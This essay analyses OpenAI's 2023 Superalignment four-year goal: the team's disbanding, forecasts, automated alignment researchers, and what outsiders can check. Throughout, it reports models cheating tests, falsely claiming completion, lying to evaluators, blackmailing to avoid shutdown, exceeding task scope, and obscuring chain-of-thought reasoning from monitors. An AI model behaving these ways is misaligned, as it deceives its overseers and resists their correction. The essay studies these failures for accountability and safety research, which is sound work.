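Suppose that each company has a 50% chance of reaching such a milestone and says nothing if it does. If it fails, it reports the failure as often as before. The serious company is now silent in 60% of cases and the unserious one in 90%. An outsider who started at even odds and sees only the silence should put the chance that the company is serious at 40%. If the outsider could also confirm that the company had failed, the chance would be 20%.

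A real attempt to check companies' promises ran into the same ambiguity. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Some of them may have had good security without disclosing it, and a score based on public disclosures can't distinguish them from companies that did nothing. The paper recommends that companies disclose how they are meeting their commitments in a form that others can verify.

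Sceptics can also dispute the assumption that serious companies usually report failure. The people who cared may have left, lawyers may advise against reporting, or the team may have drifted to other ideas in the way Ozair described. If serious companies report only 30% of their failures, they are silent 70% of the time, compared with 80% for unserious ones. An outsider who started with even odds that a company was serious would then move only to 7 to 8 after seeing it stay silent, and so would learn almost nothing.

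It may also be unclear whose seriousness is in question. If OpenAI says nothing in July 2027, its silence will be evidence about OpenAI, and perhaps about how much weight to give the next promise a research leader makes in an interview. It won't show that Leike was insincere when he promised to report failure.

The sceptics' best answer is that the evidence arrives too late. By the time someone learns in 2027 that a company wasn't serious, the company has already spent four years building more capable systems. If its competitors behave the same way, unhappy employees and customers have nowhere better to go. Earlier milestones would help with the delay, but only if outsiders could check them.

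### Working on what can be finished

A deadline might also distort the research. People with four years to show results have a reason to choose problems they can finish in that time, even if other problems matter more.

Habryka was willing to bet that most of the Superalignment team's work would look immediately useful for making money. Leike replied that some of it would, such as scalable oversight, but that most of it, such as the study of models' internal workings, probably wouldn't. Leike wanted to prioritise progress on alignment. Habryka was glad to hear it but still expected OpenAI's culture to pull the team towards commercial work. A deadline could add to that pull, since a technique that already improves a product is one of the easiest results to show.

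Habryka also thought that researchers were still too confused about the hardest parts of alignment to describe them concisely. He said he didn't know what announcement he would have wanted Einstein to write before coming up with relativity, because anyone who can write it is already most of the way to the answer. A team can only schedule tasks it can name, so its research schedule will tend to cover the parts of the problem it already understands.

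A team could finish its adversarial testing on time and still not know whether its most capable model was safe. It can train a set of misaligned models and confirm that its methods catch them all, but thezvi pointed out that the dangerous kinds of misalignment are those the team didn't anticipate or train for. Ladish was also concerned that the plan didn't explain how the team would decide that an approach had failed.

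None of this proves that the deadline made things worse, since researchers without deadlines also like problems they can solve, because they want to publish papers. OpenAI expected its research priorities to change substantially as it learned more, and thezvi accepted that starting with easier problems makes sense if they are holding up the harder ones. The risk is greatest near the deadline, when a team has to choose between finishing something minor and admitting that it hasn't solved something important.

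### Which disagreements can be tested

Some of the dispute is about values. The commenter who wanted OpenAI to stop building wouldn't change their mind because it had kept a few deadlines. Whether deadlines reassure people too much is a factual question, but it is hard to test, because nobody can see what people would have believed and done if OpenAI hadn't given a date. Four other disagreements are easier to check against the record:

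- Can outsiders judge progress? Habryka wanted OpenAI to acknowledge that even OpenAI would find it extremely difficult to tell whether it had succeeded. If well-informed people outside the company can't agree on roughly how far it has got, the deadline is a poor yardstick.
- Does the promise outlive the people who made it? After Leike and Sutskever left, someone at OpenAI could have taken over the four-year goal by name and reported on it.
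- Do the terms hold? People can compare OpenAI's later statements with what it wrote in July 2023, including the footnote about convincing other researchers.
- Does a lapse cost the company anything? The cost could be resignations, lost customers, action by regulators or the kind of dismissals that Majzoubi and colleagues found.

A stated deadline could make the alignment problem visible without making developers accountable. A company could set a four-year deadline, keep its terms fixed throughout, openly admit that it had failed, and lose nothing.

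## Whether outsiders can tell if the goal is being met

When Yudkowsky asked Leike in July 2023 how he would know if the team was failing, Leike said he would look at measurements of each part of the research, the alignment of GPT-5 and the speed of AI progress. He was describing what OpenAI's own researchers would do. People outside the company have less information, but after 41 months they have enough to try Leike's method and to check the interim milestones he gave Filan.

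### Measurements, GPT-5 and the pace of AI

Leike described to Filan a useful way to measure whether a model critiques code honestly. Researchers plant a subtle bug in a copy of a program and train the model to tell the two versions apart. Then they ask it to critique the flawed copy. If the model can identify the flawed copy 90% of the time but mentions the bug in only 50% of its critiques (these numbers are invented), it can detect many bugs that it isn't reporting. Leike called the difference the discriminator-critique gap and said that a large one would be very worrying.

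Researchers can use this test even on work too difficult for them to judge, because they know which version has the planted flaw. A company could publish the gap for each new model, and outsiders could see whether it shrinks. But even a gap of zero would only mean that the model reports the problems it can detect. Filan also worried that training might produce critiques that merely sound good to people, and Leike agreed that this was one of the key things to figure out. Measurements like this can show outsiders that one part of the research is going badly, but not how much of the whole problem is left.

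Outsiders can check the alignment of GPT-5 more easily, since anyone can test a model once it is on sale. *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay by Leike, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, relies mainly on results from automated auditing. In this test, one AI system puts a model into a situation that might bring out bad behaviour, such as an imminent shutdown, and another grades what the model does. Leike considers the test very imperfect but the best there is. Anthropic's models improved a great deal on it in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's and Google's improved too, and GPT-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

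Models look worse on harder tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' own figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

In 2023, thezvi objected that even good results might mean little for superintelligence. His example was Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and correct its own answers according to written principles. He expected it to work only on models capable enough to follow the procedure but not to get around it. If he is right, researchers could see the method succeed on one model after another and get no warning before it fails.

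Several people who work closely with current models now hold a similar view. Leike wrote that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like trying to raise a score on a test you can't see and don't fully trust. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said he thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says that basic methods of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" when models are far beyond human level.

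So thezvi seems to have been right that success with GPT-5 is weak evidence about superintelligence. Failure would have been stronger evidence, because if companies had still been unable to stop their models from blackmailing people at the end of 2025, hardly anyone would have believed that a solution for superintelligence was eighteen months away.

The pace of AI is the easiest of Leike's signs to follow from outside. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every workday by a person. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and recently joined its board, thinks there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. He gave that estimate as a private citizen (Patel,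 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Outsiders can learn from this which excuses for slow progress are still plausible, though not how alignment is going. In 2023 Leike could say that the best model wasn't good enough to help with the research. It would be hard to argue that about the models of 2026, at least for the simpler parts of the work.

### Two possible finish lines

Leike's public account in 2023 contradicts the claim that the four-year goal required only an automated alignment researcher. The claim is hearsay that an online commenter attributed to an OpenAI insider. If it were true, the goal would be much closer.

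But Leike's emphasis has since changed. In his January 2026 essay he argues that human researchers only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He thinks this is much easier than aligning superintelligence directly, because people can read and understand the work of a human-level researcher in their own field. He adds that if humans can work out how to align superintelligence, such a model can too.

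This is recognisably the plan from 2023, but what Leike then called an "instrumental goal" is now the job he sets for people, and he leaves the rest of the problem to the model. He wrote the essay as an Anthropic employee and gave no date in it, so it can't change what OpenAI promised. But it shows how the goal could change without anyone being dishonest. In July 2027, someone at OpenAI who shared Leike's view could point to a working automated researcher and believe that the human part of the job was done.

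Outsiders could fairly reply that Leike distinguishes between the two achievements. He calls the alignment of systems whose actions people can't understand "an unsolved problem", and he worries that recursive self-improvement may leave little time to solve it.

### July 2025: techniques the team could trust

Leike's two-year milestone was to have techniques good enough to align an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI disbanded the team before the two years were up, so nobody was in an obvious position to say whether the milestone had been met. The best public evidence is Leike's account of 2025 at Anthropic.

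At first, models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) misbehaved in ways that some researchers had long predicted. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept finding ways to cheat on software tests. OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and o3 lied a lot. Most of these models would resort to blackmail to avoid being discontinued. Leike got nervous enough to write an internal memo about it.

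He now says the memo didn't age well, because fairly simple interventions worked. To stop models from taking harmful actions such as blackmail when they act as agents, his colleagues made examples of good behaviour, practice scenarios and data for the system that assigns rewards. Such harmful actions fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. Anthropic released that model at the end of September 2025, almost three months after Leike's two-year mark.

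There was no such recovery in scalable oversight for hard "fuzzy" tasks, where there is no clear way to score an answer. Leike's team spent a good part of 2025 on this problem, but they made little progress and don't really know why. Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have reliable labels don't benefit much from step-by-step reasoning, so techniques that rely on reasoning don't help with them.

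By Leike's own standard, the July 2025 milestone probably could not have been met on time. He had wanted the remaining work to be overwhelmingly engineering, and a failure that nobody can explain is a research problem. It is harder to say how far the techniques fell short. Leike thinks progress on fuzzy tasks may not be essential, since researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment and can let AI systems work on those. If he is right, the techniques were nearly good enough by the end of 2025; otherwise, an important piece was still missing.

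This verdict is about the field more than about OpenAI, because Leike was describing research at one of OpenAI's competitors. It seems unlikely that OpenAI had better unpublished techniques, since Kahn quotes the company admitting in September 2026 that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

### July 2026: a mostly finished automated researcher

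Outsiders have the most evidence about the three-year mark. In 2026, several researchers connected with Anthropic built systems they called automated alignment researchers and published detailed results.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision. In this kind of research, a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than they are. The researchers measure how much of the difference between the two models the training recovers:

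performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 and the student could score 80 with perfect training, a student that scores 75 has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two human researchers spent seven days improving the best existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

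On mathematics and coding tasks that the agents had not worked on, their best method scored 0.94 and 0.47 respectively. Their second-best method made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on one of its own commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents also cheated. On mathematics tasks, one of them found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. Anthropic disqualified these entries. It also warned that the result was certainly not a sign that models had become "general-purpose alignment scientists".

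The other study is closer to ordinary alignment work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small models. For each kind of behaviour, a method's score was the geometric mean of its results on several tests. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore get zero, where an ordinary average would give it 60%.

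The best-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

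Chen and colleagues also ran a small version of the handover central to OpenAI's plan. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised that model's score on an automated audit to 65%, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. This is an impressive result for 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten behaviours that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

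Leike didn't give a test for when an automated alignment researcher is "mostly done", but he told Filan that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. By OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, agents account for about three-quarters of the total effort, and 99% would require 99 agent workdays for each human one. The comparison is rough, because the figure covers all of OpenAI's research and measures effort, including effort that agents waste, but there is still a long way to go. Kahn also reports that when agents succeeded at tasks lasting four to eight hours, a person had usually stepped in at least once, and that researchers rarely handed over high-level planning.

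Leike also divided alignment research into two kinds of task. One kind is ordinary machine learning work, such as running experiments, which he expected the rest of the industry to automate. His team was supposed to automate the other kind, which includes deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight or what to do after finishing a paper. He thought there was a lot of this work because alignment was "still so vague and confusing".

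The 2026 systems do a large share of the ordinary machine learning work. They also do some of the other work, since they choose their own methods, and Chen and colleagues found that giving them a human idea to start from didn't improve the results. But in both studies people had already chosen the problem and decided how to score it, so the systems aren't yet doing the hardest part of a researcher's job, which is defining success. Anthropic concluded from the April experiment that the main bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

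An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that the goal had not been met as of July 2026. Automated alignment researchers were good at problems with a clear score, but no public evidence showed one that could do nearly all of the work. In January, Leike described the automated alignment researcher as "in sight", which is encouraging but isn't "mostly done". Someone who thinks the unscored part of alignment research is small could reasonably call this a near miss.

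### July 2027: a solution

The solution isn't due until July 2027, and the people best placed to know agree that nobody has one yet. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, says no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Christiano told Patel in November that no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will find the answer once they are doing most of the research.

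The automated researchers would have to work quickly. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could try hundreds of ideas because each one took only about half an hour of training on a single chip. More dangerous misbehaviour may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and researchers might need many long runs to see it. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

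Outsiders will find the goal hardest to judge if OpenAI says it has succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, describe several ways automated alignment research could go wrong. The AI systems might deliberately sabotage it. People and AI might fail to find a solution and know they had failed. Or they might produce a solution that looks convincing but contains errors nobody has noticed.

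A deadline works well when a team knows it has failed, because an honest company will admit the failure when asked on that date. It doesn't help with errors that nobody has noticed, because an honest company would then announce that it had met the goal. If people took that announcement as permission to go ahead, the deadline would be worse than having none.

Bowkis and colleagues think such errors are likely even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers can't safely test a superintelligence by putting it in charge of something important, so they have to rely on weaker models and artificial tests and judge what the results mean. People are often bad at such judgements. AI systems that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't catch, and some of their mistakes will be ones that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save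 a test for hidden scheming as "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the model being tested.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. As an invented example, suppose that five checks each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the checks share a flaw that makes them all useless, perhaps because copies of the same model designed them, the chance that all five miss it rises to about 1 in 10. Someone who overlooked this possibility would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300, even if every individual result was correct.

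Leike is less worried about this, at least for the first automated researchers, because he expects people to be able to follow their work. He also suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. A commenter on his essay replied that copies of one model may all make the same subtle mistake, whereas human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Replication would catch lucky results but be much less useful against shared mistakes. The commenter also said that researchers make small judgements throughout the work, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so people can't pick out the doubtful parts and check only those.

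OpenAI anticipated part of this problem in 2023, when it said a solution had to convince the machine learning and safety community. But members of that community might not agree with each other. Transformer reports that the alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in December because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Hubinger, Greenblatt and Christiano have seen much of the same evidence and are more worried about what comes next.

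Habryka predicted in 2023 that even OpenAI would find it extremely difficult to tell whether it had succeeded. The record so far supports him on how much is left to do. But nobody in this group claims that a company has already finished, so outsiders can still say that the goal is unmet today. The disagreement would matter a great deal if OpenAI announced a solution that half the field accepted.

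### What the forecasts measure

Forecasting sites offer another way to judge progress without access to the company's research. Three questions on these sites relate directly to the four-year goal, but all are easy to misread.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* put the chance of an announcement by 30 June 2027 at 1% in June 2026, based on 218 forecasters. The question closes five days before the four years are up, so an announcement on the anniversary wouldn't count. The forecast is about an announcement rather than success, so the 1% includes both the chance that OpenAI solves the problem and says so and the chance that it says so without having solved it.

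If OpenAI would almost certainly announce a real success, forecasters must think the chance of success by that date is no more than about 1%. They must also think OpenAI is no more than about 1% likely to declare victory wrongly, or on easier terms than it set in 2023. Sceptics worry that companies will redefine their deadlines, but these forecasters don't expect OpenAI to do so by claiming that the whole problem is solved. The remaining possibilities are that OpenAI says nothing, sets a new date or admits failure.

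Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align a superintelligence* is a small play-money market with about two dozen traders, and it gave a 23% chance of "yes" in July 2025. For a "yes", OpenAI has to make an official statement after 2027, or one of its senior leaders has to say it without the others disagreeing. Saying that the problem will take a few more years also counts. If there is neither an official statement nor a clear consensus among the leaders by 1 January 2031, the answer is "no".

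A "no" could mean that OpenAI had solved the problem by 2031, that its leaders disagreed in public, or that nobody said anything, so the 77% is not the chance that OpenAI will know how to align a superintelligence. Silence probably accounts for a good part of the 77%, since the Metaculus forecasters think success by mid-2027 is very unlikely. The market is therefore close to a bet on whether OpenAI will keep Leike's promise to tell the public if it falls short, and in 2025 a handful of traders doubted that it would.

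They might be less doubtful now. In September 2026, OpenAI said something very like the required admission, but too early for it to count. A company can comfortably say it hasn't solved a problem when its own deadline is still ten months away. The same admission would be harder to make in July 2027, and by 2028 somebody would have to raise the subject again.

The Manifold prediction market *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research before 2027?* has already closed with the answer "no". Its creator required an advance about as important for alignment as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was for AI in general. Detecting a model that was only pretending to be aligned, and working out when in training the pretence began, would have qualified.

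The rules also said that the answer would be "no" if the team dissolved or significantly reorganised before announcing such a breakthrough. The question closed on 17 May, almost certainly in 2024, the month OpenAI disbanded the team. So the "no" came more than two and a half years before the period ended, and it probably reflected a decision about staffing rather than how the research was going.

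## What became of the four-year goal after the team disbanded

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in mid-May 2024, just over ten months into the four years it had allowed for solving the problem. The July 2027 deadline didn't change, but by the end of May it was hard to say who at OpenAI, if anyone, was still working towards it.

### May 2024

The team's troubles went back at least to the previous November, when OpenAI's board fired Altman with Sutskever voting in favour. Altman returned within days, after pressure from investors and employees, and Sutskever lost his board seat (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever kept his job but then seemed to disappear, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

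William Saunders resigned from the team in February 2024. In April, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, accusing them of leaking confidential information. In *OpenAI: Exodus*, thezvi counted seven safety researchers who left within six months, including the team's two leaders. Not all seven belonged to the team, but it had only about 20 people to begin with.

The leaders left in the same week. On 14 May Sutskever announced that he was leaving and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Pachocki replaced him as chief scientist. Leike's first announcement said only "I resigned." The 2023 announcement had named Leike and Sutskever as authors and Aschenbrenner as a contributor, and all three had now left OpenAI.

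Leike explained his resignation on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time and had reached a breaking point. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, a complaint that Fortune's reporting soon supported. He also wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team. Two days earlier, The Information had reported that the company's research team had absorbed it.

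Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied jointly on 18 May. They thanked Leike, described OpenAI's earlier safety work and said the future would be harder than the past. They didn't know when future systems would meet the company's safety bar for release, and they were willing to delay releases until then. They also promised to "keep doing safety research targeting different timescales". thezvi thought the reply contained nothing new. He asked GPT-4o to look for new information in it, but OpenAI had already made public everything GPT-4o suggested.

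Neither Leike nor his former bosses, Altman and Brockman, mentioned the four-year goal or its date. Altman and Brockman didn't mention the Superalignment team either. Timothy Lee, a journalist who isn't worried about AI causing human extinction, still wanted to know whether Altman had decided that AI wasn't dangerous, whether he thought the team had the wrong approach or had been badly managed by its leaders, and whether he would put its resources into a new effort. Altman and Brockman's reply made clear that they still thought there were serious risks, but it didn't answer Lee's other questions.

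Leike's omission is more surprising. He had told Filan that the public "really deserves to know how well we're doing", and that his team was accountable to its goal. One likely reason is that the goal had more than three years left, so there was no failure to announce. He did write that he was concerned OpenAI wasn't "on a trajectory" to solve a list of problems that included alignment, security and monitoring. This was a serious warning from someone well placed to give it, but outsiders couldn't tell from it whether the team had been on course to meet its goal by 2027 before things went wrong, or how much work it had left.

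People leaving OpenAI also had a financial reason to keep quiet. That same week, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had refused to sign and said he gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth. Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, apologised for the clause and promised to fix the paperwork.

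It isn't clear whether any of this affected what Leike wrote, and he was willing to criticise the company. But a promise to tell the public about failure is worth much less if the people who would know about it have signed such an agreement. Nobody could have learned about such agreements from the four-year goal, however precisely OpenAI had worded it.

### Who inherited the work

OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people according to Fortune, to other parts of the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, took over Leike's role. Schulman thought AGI might be possible within two or three years, by 2026 or 2027. If it came much sooner than expected, he said, OpenAI might want to slow down training and deployment until it was pretty sure it could handle the system safely. So he had as much reason as Leike to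 want a solution by July 2027. But Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024, which meant that the team's two leaders and Leike's successor had all left OpenAI 13 months into the four years.

There was a case for breaking up the team. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, describes the alternative to folding the researchers into the wider research organisation as keeping them "cloistered". Researchers who work apart from the people building the models may find out late what those models can do, and their colleagues may ignore their results. Leike himself had told Filan that he was at OpenAI partly because it made working closely with other teams easier.

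OpenAI had also spread alignment work across teams before, with good results. Leike told Filan that the company's earlier alignment team had two halves. One half, practical alignment, worked on OpenAI's best models at the time. After ChatGPT became a big product, that work spread to many other teams and grew to involve more than a hundred people, perhaps several hundred. The other half, scalable alignment, worked on problems that didn't exist yet and became the Superalignment team.

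The comparison is less encouraging than it looks because practical alignment improved ChatGPT, which gave product teams a strong reason to take it over. Selling a chatbot doesn't require a method for aligning a system that doesn't exist, so research on such methods probably depends more on having its own staff, budget and leaders. Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

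Much of the research continued. The Superalignment team's first paper, from December 2023, studied weak-to-strong supervision by having GPT-2 supervise GPT-4. It found that ordinary human feedback might work poorly on superhuman models, but that other methods could do substantially better. In 2026 Anthropic had its automated researchers work on the same problem. Altman and Brockman listed scalable oversight among the hard problems OpenAI still had to solve, and the company continues to publish its work on its *Alignment Research Blog*. A recent post describes a more efficient way to find the data most worth checking when evaluating a model's safety.

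OpenAI also kept the central idea of the 2023 plan. In September 2026 Pachocki named three top priorities for the company, the first of which was to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. But in 2023 the team wanted an automated researcher specifically for alignment and assumed that others would automate the rest of machine learning. OpenAI is now building one for AI research in general, which it then intends to apply to alignment.

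The four-year deadline is harder to trace. Leike and Sutskever signed the 2023 announcement, but it was a company announcement that called the Superalignment team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and said many other teams were expected to contribute. That wording suggests the goal belonged to OpenAI, so dissolving one team didn't end it. Someone could have taken over the deadline along with the research, but there is no sign that anyone did.

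### OpenAI's silence on the goal

Web and news searches turn up no statement from OpenAI withdrawing, renewing or reporting on the four-year goal. One may exist somewhere obscure, but people can't hold a company to account using a progress report they can't find.

The original announcement was still on OpenAI's website on 2 September 2026. It described the team under Sutskever and Leike as new and invited applications, without mentioning that the team had disbanded more than two years earlier. This probably doesn't mean that OpenAI still considers itself bound by the goal, because companies rarely edit old posts. Leaving the page up is better than taking it down, though, since people can check the goal's exact terms, including the footnote about convincing the research community.

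On 27 May 2024, ten days after Leike's explanation, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions across all its projects. A committee like this can advise on whether a particular model is safe enough to release, and may do so very well, without bringing anyone closer to a method for aligning superintelligence. Fortune (2024) therefore overstated the resemblance when it described Altman as leading a new team with the same charge as the old one.

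OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, says that developers shouldn't release a superintelligence until they can reliably align and control it, and that they still have technical work to do before then. A year later, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it isolates, tests and monitors its models from research through to release. The first sets out a reasonable principle and the second covers precautions with OpenAI's current models, but neither lets outsiders work out how far the company has got with the problem it set itself in 2023. By the time the second was published, OpenAI had also announced new dates, this time for automating AI research.

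Altman has defended changing his mind in general. In April 2026 The Decoder quoted his reply, from a New Yorker investigation, to criticism of his shifting commitments. He said some people want a leader who is absolutely sure of what they think and sticks with it, but the field of AI changes extremely quickly. That is a fair defence of changing a commitment, and Leike had also expected the plan to change if AI progress sped up or slowed down. But OpenAI hasn't said that it changed the four-year goal. If the company decided that four years was unrealistic, other researchers would have benefited from knowing when and why.

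So the four-year goal looks like a dropped deadline. But Leike's promise isn't due until July 2027, and OpenAI could still publish a full report then. If it did, sceptics would have to revise their view.

### The mission alignment team

Some accounts say the Superalignment team had a successor. In *OpenAI 2024-2025*, digidai (2026) identifies it as the mission alignment team, which OpenAI created in September 2024 and disbanded in early 2026. If that were right, someone at OpenAI would have been responsible for the goal for another sixteen months, and the company would have disbanded two teams responsible for it.

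The confusion is understandable, because reports of the team's job differ. Platformer says OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission. Dataconomy likewise says the team communicated OpenAI's goals to the public and to staff, but adds that its objective was to ensure that AGI follows human intent in adversarial or high-stakes situations. That objective sounds a lot like technical alignment research.

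The first fits the rest of the record better. OpenAI set up the mission alignment team four months after it had moved the Superalignment researchers into other groups. The new team was also small, and chief futurist would be an odd next job for the head of OpenAI's main research effort on superintelligence. Explaining a mission to employees and the public is worthwhile, but it could not meet the four-year goal. The end of this team is therefore very weak evidence about OpenAI's progress on alignment.

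*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson attributed the change to the routine reorganisations of a fast-moving company. The spokesperson said the team's members were doing similar work elsewhere, but couldn't say exactly where. OpenAI said something similar about the Superalignment researchers in 2024, and it may well be true both times. But once a company has spread a team's work across several departments, journalists no longer have an obvious person to ask about its progress.

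### What Leike and Sutskever did next

Leike went to Anthropic within weeks, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Leike could have said that his new team still aimed for mid-2027, and Sutskever could have made that date the deadline for his whole company.

Neither Leike nor Sutskever seems to have publicly recommitted to the four-year goal. Leike's January 2026 essay on alignment gives no date for a solution, and the founding statement of Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, gives one goal and one product but no schedule. Either man might still privately have 2027 as a target. Sutskever still considers the old team's work important. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that he testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, that the team had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term".

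There are good reasons not to carry a deadline from one company to another. The four-year goal assumed OpenAI's models, staff and promised computing power, which Leike and Sutskever left behind. A new employer might also not want to adopt a competitor's target. But not carrying the deadline over means that it depended on two people staying in their jobs, even though it was nominally a commitment by a company with hundreds of other employees.

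The team's disbanding also separated the people who knew most about the plan from the company that owed the report. Leike has said a good deal publicly about how his approach is going, as he promised Filan he would. But his evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, and he can't speak for OpenAI.

### Pachocki's essay

The nearest thing to a report from OpenAI is *An Alien Mind*, which Pachocki published on 6 September 2026. He begins in mid-2023, when he and a colleague saw the first results that convinced them they could scale up reasoning models. They spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes, and wondering how to alert people. OpenAI announced the four-year goal around the same time, but Pachocki doesn't mention the goal, the team or the date.

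Leike had told Filan that his team would have to tell the public if it fell short. He told Wiblin separately that the team would also publish its evidence and argue that AI companies should slow down and put more resources into alignment. Pachocki comes close to doing all of this.

His statement that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer covers every company, so it goes further than the admission Leike had in mind. But it is narrower in that it concerns only whether a company can responsibly train its next few models at full speed. A company might be able to do that and still have no idea how to align a superintelligence.

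Pachocki also describes two kinds of training OpenAI has tried and the weakness of each. The first rewards a model for behaving well while it learns to complete tasks. It works well on average but depends on training having covered the right situations. He cites a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. The second builds on good patterns in the text a model first learned from, but later training on very hard objectives can teach the model to distort its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

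OpenAI's main way of checking the results has been to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company avoids training on this reasoning directly, so that models have no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. Pachocki reports that OpenAI is less and less able to rely on this method. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

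Pachocki considers generalisation the hardest part of alignment, meaning whether a model will apply what it has learned in situations unlike its training. He acknowledges that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of this and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI. In 2023 Leike told Filan that his team had recently started work on the same question, and that Sutskever had been raising it a lot. Pachocki's essay can therefore be read as a report of disappointing progress on one part of the Superalignment plan.

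Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common and wants widely mandated safety standards. He also says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it needs to. These positions go at least as far as the call to slow down that Leike described to Wiblin.

The essay doesn't mention that OpenAI once hoped to have the problem solved by the following July, or that its head of alignment had wanted the automated alignment researcher mostly finished by the time the essay appeared. Pachocki doesn't say how far behind that schedule OpenAI is, and he gives no new date for a solution.

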